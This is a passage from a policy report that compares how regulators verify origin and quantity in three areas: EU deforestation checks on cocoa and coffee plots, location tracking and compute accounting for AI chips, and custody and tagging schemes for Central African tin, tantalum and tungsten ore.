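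Fifteen plots are too few to estimate an error rate, but they were enough to show the inspectors that maps could not establish whether the plots were coffee farms. The inspectors asked the company for other evidence. Farm records, land documents and geotagged photographs of coffee trees visibly older than the cut-off date can help.

Better maps would reduce the number of farmers who have to go through this. Solidaridad's *Mitigating False Positives in Agroforestry Supply Chains* (2026) describes the development organisation's attempt to improve them by combining machine learning, high-resolution images and field checks in coffee and cocoa areas. Solidaridad puts its own method's false positives at 4% to 11%. If that is the share of clean plots wrongly flagged, a cooperative with 1,000 clean plots would still have 40 to 110 to defend.

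Small clearings cause the opposite error. Under the EUDR, land must measure at least half a hectare to count as forest, but turning any part of that forest into farmland, however small, is a breach. A clearing of a tenth of a hectare covers about ten pixels on the Commission's map, and cloud or overhanging trees can hide it. If 1,000 farmers each cleared that much, they would clear 100 hectares of forest. The European Forest Institute says operators should admit what their images cannot detect and send people to the farm when they have reason for concern.

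Comparing several maps helps. The coffee company checked its plots against the Commission's map, Global Forest Watch and, for Brazil, the government's monitoring data. But agreement between maps is weaker evidence if they share sources, and the Commission's map includes tree-cover data from the World Resources Institute, which also runs Global Forest Watch. Some companies in the trials could not have said whether their maps shared sources, because they had bought their risk analysis from another firm and knew its conclusion but little about the data or assumptions behind it.

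The EUDR also requires growers to follow local law, so official forest boundaries matter too. In the Indonesian shipment, 18% of the smallholders farmed land that the state had classed as forest in 2014, although it had no forest and the plantations were already there. A satellite image would show that these farmers had not caused deforestation, but not whether their farms were legal.

### Clean land, unknown beans

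Suppose a trader in Ghana buys cocoa beans from a farmer who cleared forest in 2023, and ships them under the coordinates of an older farm nearby. The older farm's mapped boundary is accurate and its owner has grown cocoa there for decades, so an inspector who checks the plot will find nothing wrong with it.

Good coordinates and a good map can prove that nobody cleared a plot of land after 2020, but not that the beans came from that plot or that the trader left no bad plots out of the file. Inspectors in the coffee trial asked how the company made sure that it had stopped buying from deforested plots and had not merely deleted them from its data. The file can't show which happened, because the bad plot disappears from it either way. Deleted books would disappear from a developer's training data in the same way.

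Nobody knows how often exporters will deliberately submit false or borrowed coordinates. There is little public evidence of it so far, because the law does not yet apply and exporters have had little to gain from faking them. Some farms are known to have been recorded at the centre of a village, but the European Forest Institute attributes this to human error. Brazil's cattle trade, in which animals move between ranches before slaughter, offers a longer record of what happens when goods from elsewhere can be sold as if they came from clean land.

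Coordinates make a false claim about a crop's origin more specific than a supplier's signed promise would. A trader who falsely gives another farm's location has to identify that farm in a European database, and operators must keep their records for at least five years. An inspector can later check the location against better maps, or visit the farm and ask the owner who bought the crop. The visit matters more when the coordinates belong to another farm, since even a perfect map would show no violation there.

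### Comparing the harvest with the land

A plausibility check can limit how many beans a trader ships under one farm's coordinates. The inspector divides the declared weight by the declared area and asks whether the land could have produced that much. In the palm oil trial, the Spanish authority said it does a basic version of this check.

Write *A* for the declared area and *y* for the highest yield per hectare that the inspector will accept. A shipment passes if its weight is no more than *yA*. Now let *Q* be the true output of the land and *L* the weight of beans that the trader adds from somewhere else. The shipment weighs *Q* + *L*, so it passes as long as *Q* + *L* ≤ *yA*. The most that the trader can launder is therefore

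*L* = *yA* − *Q*,

or the allowed yield times the area, minus the true output.

Suppose a cocoa cooperative has 1,000 hectares that yield half a tonne each. The numbers are illustrative, but the yield is realistic. Ezeamalu and Angel (2026) report in *West Africa cocoa sector struggles to meet EU anti-deforestation rules* that the Nigerian exporter Sunbeth Global mapped 124,000 hectares that supply about 60,000 tonnes, or 0.48 tonnes per hectare. If the inspector accepts up to 0.8 tonnes per hectare, to allow for good soil and good years, the cooperative can ship 800 tonnes although it grows only 500. The other 300 tonnes, or 37.5% of the shipment, can come from freshly cleared land. That share would be the same for a cooperative of any size with the same yield and limit.

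The formula assumes that the whole crop goes into the shipment. If farmers sell part of it to someone else, *Q* is only the remainder, and the trader has more room to add crops grown elsewhere.

| Illustrative case | Declared area (hectares) | Allowed weight (tonnes) | Genuine beans in the shipment (tonnes) | Room for laundering (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole crop shipped, limit of 0.8 tonnes per hectare | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 300 |
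| Farmers sell half their crop to another buyer | 1,000 | 800 | 250 | 550 |
| Trader lists 500 extra hectares that supplied nothing | 1,500 | 1,200 | 500 | 700 |
| Inspector lowers the limit to 0.6 tonnes per hectare | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 100 |

Lowering the limit works, but it hurts honest farmers. A cooperative with younger trees might grow 0.7 tonnes per hectare, and with a limit of 0.6 it would have to explain its yield after every harvest. Yields also vary with weather, soil and farming method, so a single national limit will be too high for some farms and too low for others.

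The European Commission lets traders in bulk commodities declare more plots than they used, since a trader who stores many farmers' crops together may not know which ones went into a given shipment. According to the European Forest Institute, a trader that does not empty a silo between batches must declare production sites for at least twice the silo's capacity, so a 1,000-tonne silo needs plots that account for 2,000 tonnes. The extra plots make it more likely that the file includes every farm whose crop is in the silo, but they make the comparison of weight with area much less useful.

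The coffee inspectors found this slack. In every shipment except the Brazilian one, the declared land had produced surprisingly little coffee per hectare. The European Forest Institute gives several plausible reasons, including farmers who sell to more than one buyer, companies that list extra plots to be safe, and errors in converting the weight of coffee cherries to green beans. It advises inspectors not to treat a low figure as a breach on its own, which is fair to farmers. But a low figure also means that the trader could have added a lot of outside coffee without reaching the limit, and an inspector who looks only for suspiciously high yields will miss it.

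The check is weaker still for small farms. A plot of four hectares or less needs only a single point, which doesn't show its area, so the inspector has to get the size from another source. If a farm covers one hectare and the inspector assumes four, the allowed weight is four times too high. About 90% of the world's coffee comes from smallholders with plots of less than four hectares.

Several importers can also declare the same farms. If two importers each declare the cooperative's 1,000 hectares, each can ship 800 tonnes and pass, although the land grows only 500 tonnes. To catch this, authorities would have to add up the quantities in all the statements that mention a plot over the whole harvest. This would be easier with a shared identifier such as the AgStack GeoID, which the European Forest Institute describes as giving the same code to everyone who submits the same boundaries. Even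 then, the total would cover only goods bound for the EU, so a farmer could sell a clean crop in Asia and still let a trader use the farm's coordinates for a European shipment.

Even a loose limit has some value, because without one a trader could ship a whole district's cocoa under the coordinates of a single clean farm. A limit forces large-scale launderers to use many farms' coordinates, and an inspector might ask questions at any of those farms. Palm oil companies object that the comparison means little once a mill has pooled fruit from many farms. That is true of individual plots, but an inspector can still compare the mill's total output with the total area that supplied it.

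### Who pays for the mapping

Exporters have borne much of the cost so far. Ezeamalu and Angel report that Sunbeth spent three years on its mapping, at $30 to $70 per tonne of cocoa. Starlink Global and Ideal, Nigeria's largest cocoa exporter, put its costs for mapping and tracing at $40 to $80 per tonne. Both have had trouble passing these costs on to European buyers. A former cocoa trader expects compliant beans to be scarce in Europe for about two years and says exporters who have paid for maps may eventually earn a premium.

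Smallholders need a buyer willing to map their farms. Ojo Ayaninuola, a cocoa farmer in south-western Nigeria, was reluctant to let anyone map his. He agreed after Sunbeth, which buys all his beans, warned that he could lose access to the EU market. Many of his neighbours sell to smaller traders who don't offer mapping. Industry experts estimate that farmers who grow more than half of Nigeria's cocoa could fail to meet the rules. In Ivory Coast, the research group Trase found that only about half of the cocoa was traceable to where it grew.

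Governments can spread the cost by building one shared register. Colombia's coffee growers' federation holds records of about 1.8 million coffee plots and, with the farmers' consent, gives registered exporters their suppliers' coordinates for free. Uganda's programme has mapped nearly a million farmers, and its software runs more than 150 automatic checks on each record for faults such as overlaps and duplicates. But by late 2025 Uganda had secured only about 14 billion of the 36 billion shillings it needed. Although Europe buys about 65% of Liberia's cocoa and coffee, Liberia's regulator admitted in allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) that the country had no farm mapping in September 2026.

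The EU's December 2025 amendment (Council of the European Union, 2025) sets lighter requirements for people and small firms in low-risk countries who sell their own produce on the EU market or export it themselves. They file a single simplified declaration and can in some cases give a postal address instead of coordinates. Most West African cocoa farmers will not benefit, because they sell to traders and do not export their own beans.

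A farmer without coordinates cannot get the European price, even if the farm is a century old. A neighbour with a mapped farm can sell that farmer's beans as part of his own harvest, and checking the weight will not reveal this as long as the total stays under the yield limit. Some of the beans sold under another farm's coordinates may therefore come from land that nobody cleared after 2020, grown by people whose farms no exporter found worth mapping.

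## Proving where AI chips are and how much computing was done

Chips are the part of AI most like plots of farmland. They are physical objects that an inspector can count, and only a few companies make them. An exporter can map a plot once because it doesn't move, but a rack of chips inspected in Malaysia can leave the country the next day, so someone has to keep checking where it is. A working chip makes this easier because it can reply to a signal sent over a network.

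Most work on checking where AI chips are concerns US export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to find out whether chips sold to buyers in Singapore or Malaysia stayed there.

### Chips that left their declared destination

*Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, which researches computing trends, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate's 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million chips.

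Epoch AI based this figure on two estimates. One takes the chip diversions reported in indictments and press investigations and scales them up to account for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each sells. The medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, although some of the same chips probably appear in both. The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI put it at 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

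The publicly alleged smuggling cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and most have not yet been tested in court. In the largest, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 80,000 chips, but prosecutors state only that $510 million worth reached China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at its sites, leaving some 50,000 unaccounted for. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

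On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Senators asked him repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and got no number, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

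### What a network delay can prove

The leading proposal for tracking chips relies on the speed of light. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the distance *d* to the chip, in kilometres, therefore satisfies

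*d* ≤ 200,000 × *t* ÷ 2.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server that timed it, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that limit. Indirect cables, busy routers and the chip's own processing add delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit.

Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip that replies to a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China. Even if the signal travelled the whole way by radio, at 300,000 km per second, the chip could be at most 1,500 km away. Hanoi is a harder case because it is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. If signals travel through optical fibre, at about 200,000 km per second, a landmark there could rule out China only for chips that reply within about 1.4 milliseconds.

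A chip's owner can slow its reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. As *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out, a short delay therefore shows that a chip is near the landmark, but a long delay does not show that it is outside a forbidden country. The test's usefulness thus depends on who has the burden of proof. If BIS had to prove that a chip was in China, the owner could defeat the test by adding delay. If the owner has to prove that the chip is in Singapore, a slow reply fails the test and the owner must find other evidence, as the importer of a detained shirt must.

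Using several landmarks narrows the estimate, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. The researchers who developed the topology certificates used 167 landmarks to place an older Nvidia processor, the V100, within 270 km of its declared site, and rejected all 11 decoys they tested. They placed a newer processor, the B200, within 44 km, helped by denser landmarks nearby. Two chips are a small sample, but either result would be precise enough to tell Singapore from China.

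*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that engineers can narrow the estimate further by learning how long signals normally take between particular places. This accounts for detours and congestion but gives up some of the physical guarantee. An owner with an unusually fast private line could beat the normal delay and make a chip seem closer than it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists such lines among the method's known weaknesses.

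### Keys, landmarks and a register

The secret key prevents other computers near the landmark from replying in the chip's place, unless someone copies the key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that a person with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by measurable traits of its hardware instead, and in small-scale tests they re-identified up to 100% of chips. Nobody has shown that this works across hundreds of thousands of chips that age and run at different temperatures.

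The landmark servers must also be trustworthy, since anyone who controls one can falsify its timings. A chip's location is of little use unless the regulator knows where the chip is supposed to be, which requires a register of serial numbers, owners and sites. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommends in *Tracking AI Chips* that one body keep track of each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times.

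All this would cost little by the industry's standards. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that the whole system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Newer IAPS work by Avellar and Grunewald estimates up to $1 million for the chip software alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even the higher estimate is small compared with one $2.5 billion smuggling case.

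The harder limitation is that the check works only once the chip is installed and connected. A chip in a warehouse or shipping container cannot reply, and neither can one that a smuggler keeps off the network. A missing reply gives investigators a reason to look for the chip but doesn't show them where it is. CSET still considers network checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, the most feasible approach, but says the debate has paid too little attention to the shortcomings of these checks.

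### Inspecting and recalling chips

Inspections can also fail. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers, with serial-number stickers, after the real ones had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the equipment runs. They also want inspectors to check the credentials of whoever shows them around, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

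Their most original suggestion is to recall chips at random. The regulator would pick serial numbers from the register and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest US embassy or trade office. Data centres already replace failed chips (about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 processors), so removing a few more would not disrupt them much.

A small sample would detect large losses. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 processors really were missing, each random request would have had a 37% chance of selecting a missing one, and ten requests would have had a 99% chance of selecting at least one. Small losses are harder to detect. If only 1% of a fleet were missing, the regulator would need about 300 requests for a 95% chance of selecting a missing processor. EU inspectors can't check cocoa this way, because the beans are interchangeable.

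### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among network checks, on-site audits and other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", because an owner who knows the date can move equipment beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the Supermicro allegations suggest the worry is realistic.

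The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

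Nvidia's own products partly support Foster. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips, known as "neoclouds", must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

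Under this arrangement, Nvidia would have a conflict of interest because it would be checking customers whose orders it wants to keep, so CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers. The requirement applies to neoclouds that deal openly with Nvidia, but a smuggler's customer has no reason to install the software. Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

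The bill is one of three chip-security measures that the Senate is considering for its annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed adding stronger chip restrictions to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress has not yet passed the measures.

Nvidia has also objected to "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, replies that the text expressly rules out requiring a kill switch. Foreign buyers may still be suspicious. In July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips already had location tracking and remote shutdown (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

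A location check doesn't have to reveal exactly where a chip is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure processor that would contact the landmark without identifying itself, work out its position and report only that it was in a permitted area. But EU inspectors need the exact outline of a large farm, which is why Indonesia's restrictions on map data caused so much trouble. The owner of the chips would still have to trust that the processor did nothing else.

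### Choke points and customer checks

Chips pass from a few makers to many buyers, unlike tantalum, which passes from many mines to a few smelters. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Avellar and Grunewald describe how a handful of large distributors then supply a scattered network of resellers. A regulator could therefore count nearly all chips as they leave the factory, but would start to lose track of them among the resellers. Even so, a chip register would start with a reliable total, which gives it an advantage over any register of farms.

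Buyers have also evaded controls at the factory. The Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. US rules now presume that an advanced chip from a designer without approved status is a restricted AI chip, unless the manufacturer can rebut that presumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS narrowed the ways of doing so in November. This resembles the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, except that the presumption concerns what the product is and for whom the factory made it.

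Cloud providers are another choke point, because a customer can use a chip without possessing it. The same November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that will supply significant amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The Bureau wrote the rule to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy.

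Such checks borrow from the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. In Avellar and Grunewald's more demanding version, a chip seller would collect the buyer's ownership structure, the names of its directors and main shareholders, its intended use and the addresses of its sites. The seller would then check this information against US sanctions and export lists, and an accredited auditor could review the work. Avellar and Grunewald also propose tracing a random sample of chips through invoices and shipping papers, which they compare to the custody tracing that companies use for the EU deforestation law. They expect this tracing to stop only unsophisticated smugglers, since people can forge documents.

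Megaspeed is a good test of customer checks. According to McGuire, who draws on reporting by *The New York Times*, it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly created Singapore company. It had no customers, no experience and $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year, yet it later bought billions of dollars of chips. Sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singapore company. Its papers were accurate but could still mislead, just as a supplier can give the correct coordinates of a clean farm for beans grown elsewhere.

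Anyone checking thoroughly would at least have asked how such a small company could pay for so many chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers. A cloud customer could similarly spread its work over several providers to stay below a reporting threshold. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want providers to share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. That would help investigators, but competitors would also learn a good deal about each other's business unless someone limited what they could see.

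### Counting the computing in a training run

Suppose every chip is where it should be. A government that supervises large training runs, as South Korea does above a threshold, still has to know how much computing took place. For a language model with *N* parameters (its weights) and *D* training tokens, a common estimate of the compute *C* is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the chips do per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* is the number in use.

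Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second might average 40% of that, because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 chips does 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and finishes in about 984,000 seconds, or a little over 11 days. The run uses 4.375 million chip-hours.

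An auditor can make the same calculation in reverse. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers report each customer's compute twice a year. The provider would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the average share of that speed they achieved (utilisation) and the seconds they were active, then compare the result with billed hours. A provider that had not measured utilisation could estimate it from electricity use. If a developer declares a run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the records show 4.375 million chip-hours, the two figures are consistent.

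This is a plausibility check, as loose as comparing a harvest with the farm's area. If the developer kept the 16,000 chips for 30 days, the records would show 11.52 million chip-hours, and the declared run would account for 38% of them. The developer might have left the chips idle for the rest of the month or used them to train an undeclared model with more compute than the declared one.

| Illustrative case, at a true utilisation of 40% | Chip-hours recorded (thousands) | Chip-hours the real run needed (thousands) | Compute that the difference could hide |
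| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer has the chips only for the declared run | 4,375 | 4,375 | None |
| Developer keeps the chips for 30 days and calls the rest idle | 11,520 | 4,375 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Developer claims that the chips averaged only 30% of peak speed | 5,833 | 4,375 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Developer trains on 10 trillion tokens but declares 15 trillion | 4,375 | 2,917 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

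Chip auditors have some advantages over cocoa inspectors. Chipmakers publish each chip's peak speed, while a farm's maximum yield depends on soil and weather. Idle chips also draw less power than busy ones, so an electricity meter could expose the false claim that chips were idle. It would not expose the inflated token count, because the chips would have been busy for as long as the developer said.

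Honest developers also use chips for more than the final training run. They test ideas, restart failed runs and answer customers' questions. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) also adds a great deal of computing that the 6*ND formula does not cover. An auditor who questioned every unexplained hour would spend most of their time examining ordinary research, much like an inspector who set the yield limit too low.

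### Proposals to verify training runs

Yonadav Shavit set out the basic design in a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they were working on. The developer would keep records of each training run to account for those snapshots, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips. Governments would also track the supply of chips so nobody could gather a large number outside the system.

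Later proposals keep the three parts but are meant to rely less on the developer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests using devices vetted by both sides to record a random sample of the data passing between parts of a cluster. Inspectors could then use separate, trusted chips to test whether the declared model, data and code had the required properties. Inflating the token count, as in the table, would then be much riskier for the developer. The recordings would also contain fragments of a very valuable model, so the developer would need strong assurances about who could read them.

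Baker and colleagues would also check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture to destruction, to find undeclared clusters. Avellar and Grunewald give a historical reason for such checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency once concentrated on inspecting particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. By Epoch AI's median estimate, enough AI chips have already been smuggled to build about 40 clusters the size of the one in the example.

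Better training methods weaken any rule based on a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, matching the example model's abilities after three years would take one-eighth as much compute, or about 34 hours on the same cluster. A government could lower its threshold to keep up, but it would then have to audit many more companies, including some doing nothing unusual. Avellar and Grunewald add that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may never need exceptional amounts of compute.

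A satellite image can show the EU's inspectors the harm itself, a plot cleared of forest, but a chip's location doesn't show what the chip is being used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article overstates its case when it calls tracking infeasible, given what Nvidia has since deployed, but it is right about this limitation.

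Compute accounting does not show which data a model was trained on, because the operations are the same whatever the text. Training on 15 trillion tokens would take 4.375 million chip-hours whether the tokens were licensed or pirated. To tell the difference, an inspector would need a record that ties the computing to particular data. Cryptographic training records have been proposed for this purpose.

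## Tags, permits and the mixing of goods

An inspector who knows the location of a farm or a chip still needs chain-of-custody records to connect that place with the product on sale. Miners, ranchers and cocoa traders have kept such records for years, and investigators have documented how people enter illicit goods in them as legitimate.

### Four custody models

Sustainability schemes mostly use four custody models, which allow different amounts of mixing. Suppose one cocoa cooperative grows 60 tonnes of certified beans and another grows 40. Their trader also handles 300 tonnes of ordinary beans, and no beans get lost on the way.

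If the trader preserves the identity of the beans, each cooperative's crop travels in its own labelled lot. A chocolate maker who buys the 60-tonne lot can name the cooperative that grew the beans.

If the trader only segregates certified beans from ordinary ones, it can store the two certified crops in the same silo. The chocolate maker can then say that all its beans came from certified farms, but it won't know which cooperative grew any particular bean.

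Under mass balance, a trader with 100 tonnes of certified beans and 300 tonnes of uncertified beans can mix them in one silo and sell any 100 tonnes as certified. If the beans mix evenly, a quarter of each sack is certified, but otherwise a sack sold as certified may contain no certified beans.

Under book and claim, producers sell certificates separately from the beans. The cooperatives sell their crop locally as ordinary cocoa and sell certificates for 100 tonnes to a chocolate maker on another continent, whose own beans can come from anywhere.

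| Custody model | What the trader may mix | Certified beans in the buyer's 100 tonnes | What the buyer may truthfully claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity preserved | Nothing | 100 tonnes, in two labelled lots | This cooperative grew these beans |
| Segregated | Certified beans with each other | 100 tonnes | Certified farms grew all these beans |
| Mass balance | Certified beans with ordinary beans | 25 tonnes if the silo is evenly mixed; otherwise unknown | Certified farms supplied as many tonnes as we bought |
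| Book and claim | Anything | Possibly none | We paid to support 100 tonnes of certified production |

The looser models are cheaper because they don't require a second silo. They can also reward good farmers well, since the cooperatives can earn a premium on 100 tonnes in every case. But they are a poor fit for laws meant to keep bad goods out. Some of the 300 ordinary tonnes may come from freshly cleared forest, and under mass balance those beans can end up in the buyer's chocolate. The EUDR therefore requires an importer to leave out a whole mixed batch if part of it has no known origin.

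All four models assume that the 100 tonnes were genuine when the cooperatives first weighed them. If 30 of those tonnes came from a neighbour's illegal farm, the trader can follow the strictest model exactly and still deliver 30 illegal tonnes.

### How a bag of ore gets its tag

The International Tin Supply Chain Initiative, or ITSCI, tries to keep ore from approved mines separate from other ore. It covers tin, tantalum and tungsten from the DRC, Rwanda, Burundi and Uganda. The tin and tantalum industry associations ran it until May 2026, when a separate non-profit organisation took over.

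According to ITSCI's *Providing Support for Due Diligence to Enable Responsible Trade*, its field staff first visit a mine to check conditions and estimate how much it should produce. If they approve the mine, ITSCI gives numbered tags to government agents, who attach a tag to each bag and enter its details in a logbook. Staff make similar entries when the bag reaches a processor and then an exporter. ITSCI's data centre checks the entries for errors and anomalies.

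The exporter sells the ore to a smelter, often through a trading company abroad. The smelter extracts the metal with heat and acid, and after that nobody can match the metal to a particular bag of ore. Electronics companies therefore depend on what the smelter learned about its ore.

Rwandan law requires companies to trace minerals before exporting them. An untagged bag is therefore hard to sell legally, so tags themselves are valuable, and anyone with spare tags could sell them to smugglers.

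### More ore than the mines produced

*ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* (2022), by Global Witness, which investigates links between natural resources and conflict, gives an example from Nzibira in the eastern DRC. In the first three months of 2021, government agents tagged 82,859 kg of ore as coming from seven approved mines. Government and industry officials estimated that those mines had produced only 16,128 kg. About 80% of the tagged ore, nearly 67 tonnes, must therefore have come from somewhere else. At one mine, Chembeke, agents tagged 22,825 kg, though its estimated output was 348 kg.

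The production estimates are the weak part of this calculation, because small-scale miners rarely keep good accounts. But even if the seven mines had produced twice the estimate, 61% of the tagged ore would still be unexplained.

ITSCI replied that about 18 other mines in the area were mostly active and could account for the difference. Global Witness answered that the official records attributed none of the ore to those mines. Even if ITSCI was right and the ore was legitimate, the agents had recorded the wrong mine for most of it.

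Farther north, in Masisi territory, the mining company SMB left ITSCI, while the neighbouring SAKIMA concession stayed in. SMB's recorded output of coltan, the ore that contains tantalum, fell from 800 tonnes in 2017 to barely 120 in 2021, while SAKIMA's rose from just over 100 tonnes to 843. ITSCI attributed much of SMB's decline to the loss of a river where miners washed ore. But a UN source who studied aerial images found well over a thousand miners still at work on SMB's land and several of SAKIMA's mines almost deserted. Global Witness concluded that people were carrying ore from SMB's land to SAKIMA's to have it tagged.

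ITSCI (2022) rejected all the allegations of wrongdoing and called the first report's picture "sensationalised and exaggerated".

### Coltan from Rubaya

The mines around the town of Rubaya, also in Masisi, supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. M23, an armed group that fights alongside Rwandan troops, captured them on 30 April 2024. ITSCI suspended all tagging in Masisi on 8 May, so nobody could legitimately put an ITSCI tag on Rubaya's coltan after that.

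The mines kept working. The Group of Experts that monitors sanctions on the DRC estimated that M23 controlled the trade in about 120 tonnes of coltan a month (United Nations, 2024). It based the estimate on witnesses' accounts of four or five vehicles leaving Rubaya twice a week, each able to carry up to five tonnes. Full vehicles would have moved roughly 170 to 220 tonnes a month, so the estimate is consistent with some being partly full or carrying other minerals. M23 taxed coltan at $7 a kilogram, or $840,000 a month on 120 tonnes.

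The experts traced the route to the Rwandan border. Satellite images showed heavy trucks at the point where the vehicles unloaded. Traders then mixed the ore with ore produced in Rwanda. The United Nations report calls this the most significant contamination of the region's supply chains for these minerals in a decade.

Smuggling seems to have grown since then. Bloomberg's *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at ‘unprecedented levels’, UN says* (2025) reports that the experts' next findings again described mixing that gave looted ore a Rwandan origin on paper. Miningmx's *UN names Rwandan firm in Congo mineral trafficking* reports that 195 tonnes of smuggled minerals crossed into Rwanda in the last week of March 2025 alone. In September 2026 Amnesty International also accused M23 of trafficking gold and coltan to Rwanda (allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa*, 2026).

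Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (June 2026) estimates that smugglers took at least 1,400 tonnes of coltan to Rwanda in the first year after M23 captured the mines. The UN's rate of 120 tonnes a month would give 1,440 tonnes over a year, so the Global Witness estimate may not be independent of the UN's.

In the newer investigation, four traders told Global Witness that they had sold smuggled Rubaya coltan to exporters in ITSCI, and that the coltan received ITSCI tags. One said the exporter came and put the tags on. Another said he could call the Rwandan mining authorities, who would bring as many tags as he needed. A third picked up tags at Kibumba, near the border, so his ore had Rwandan papers before it reached Kigali, the capital.

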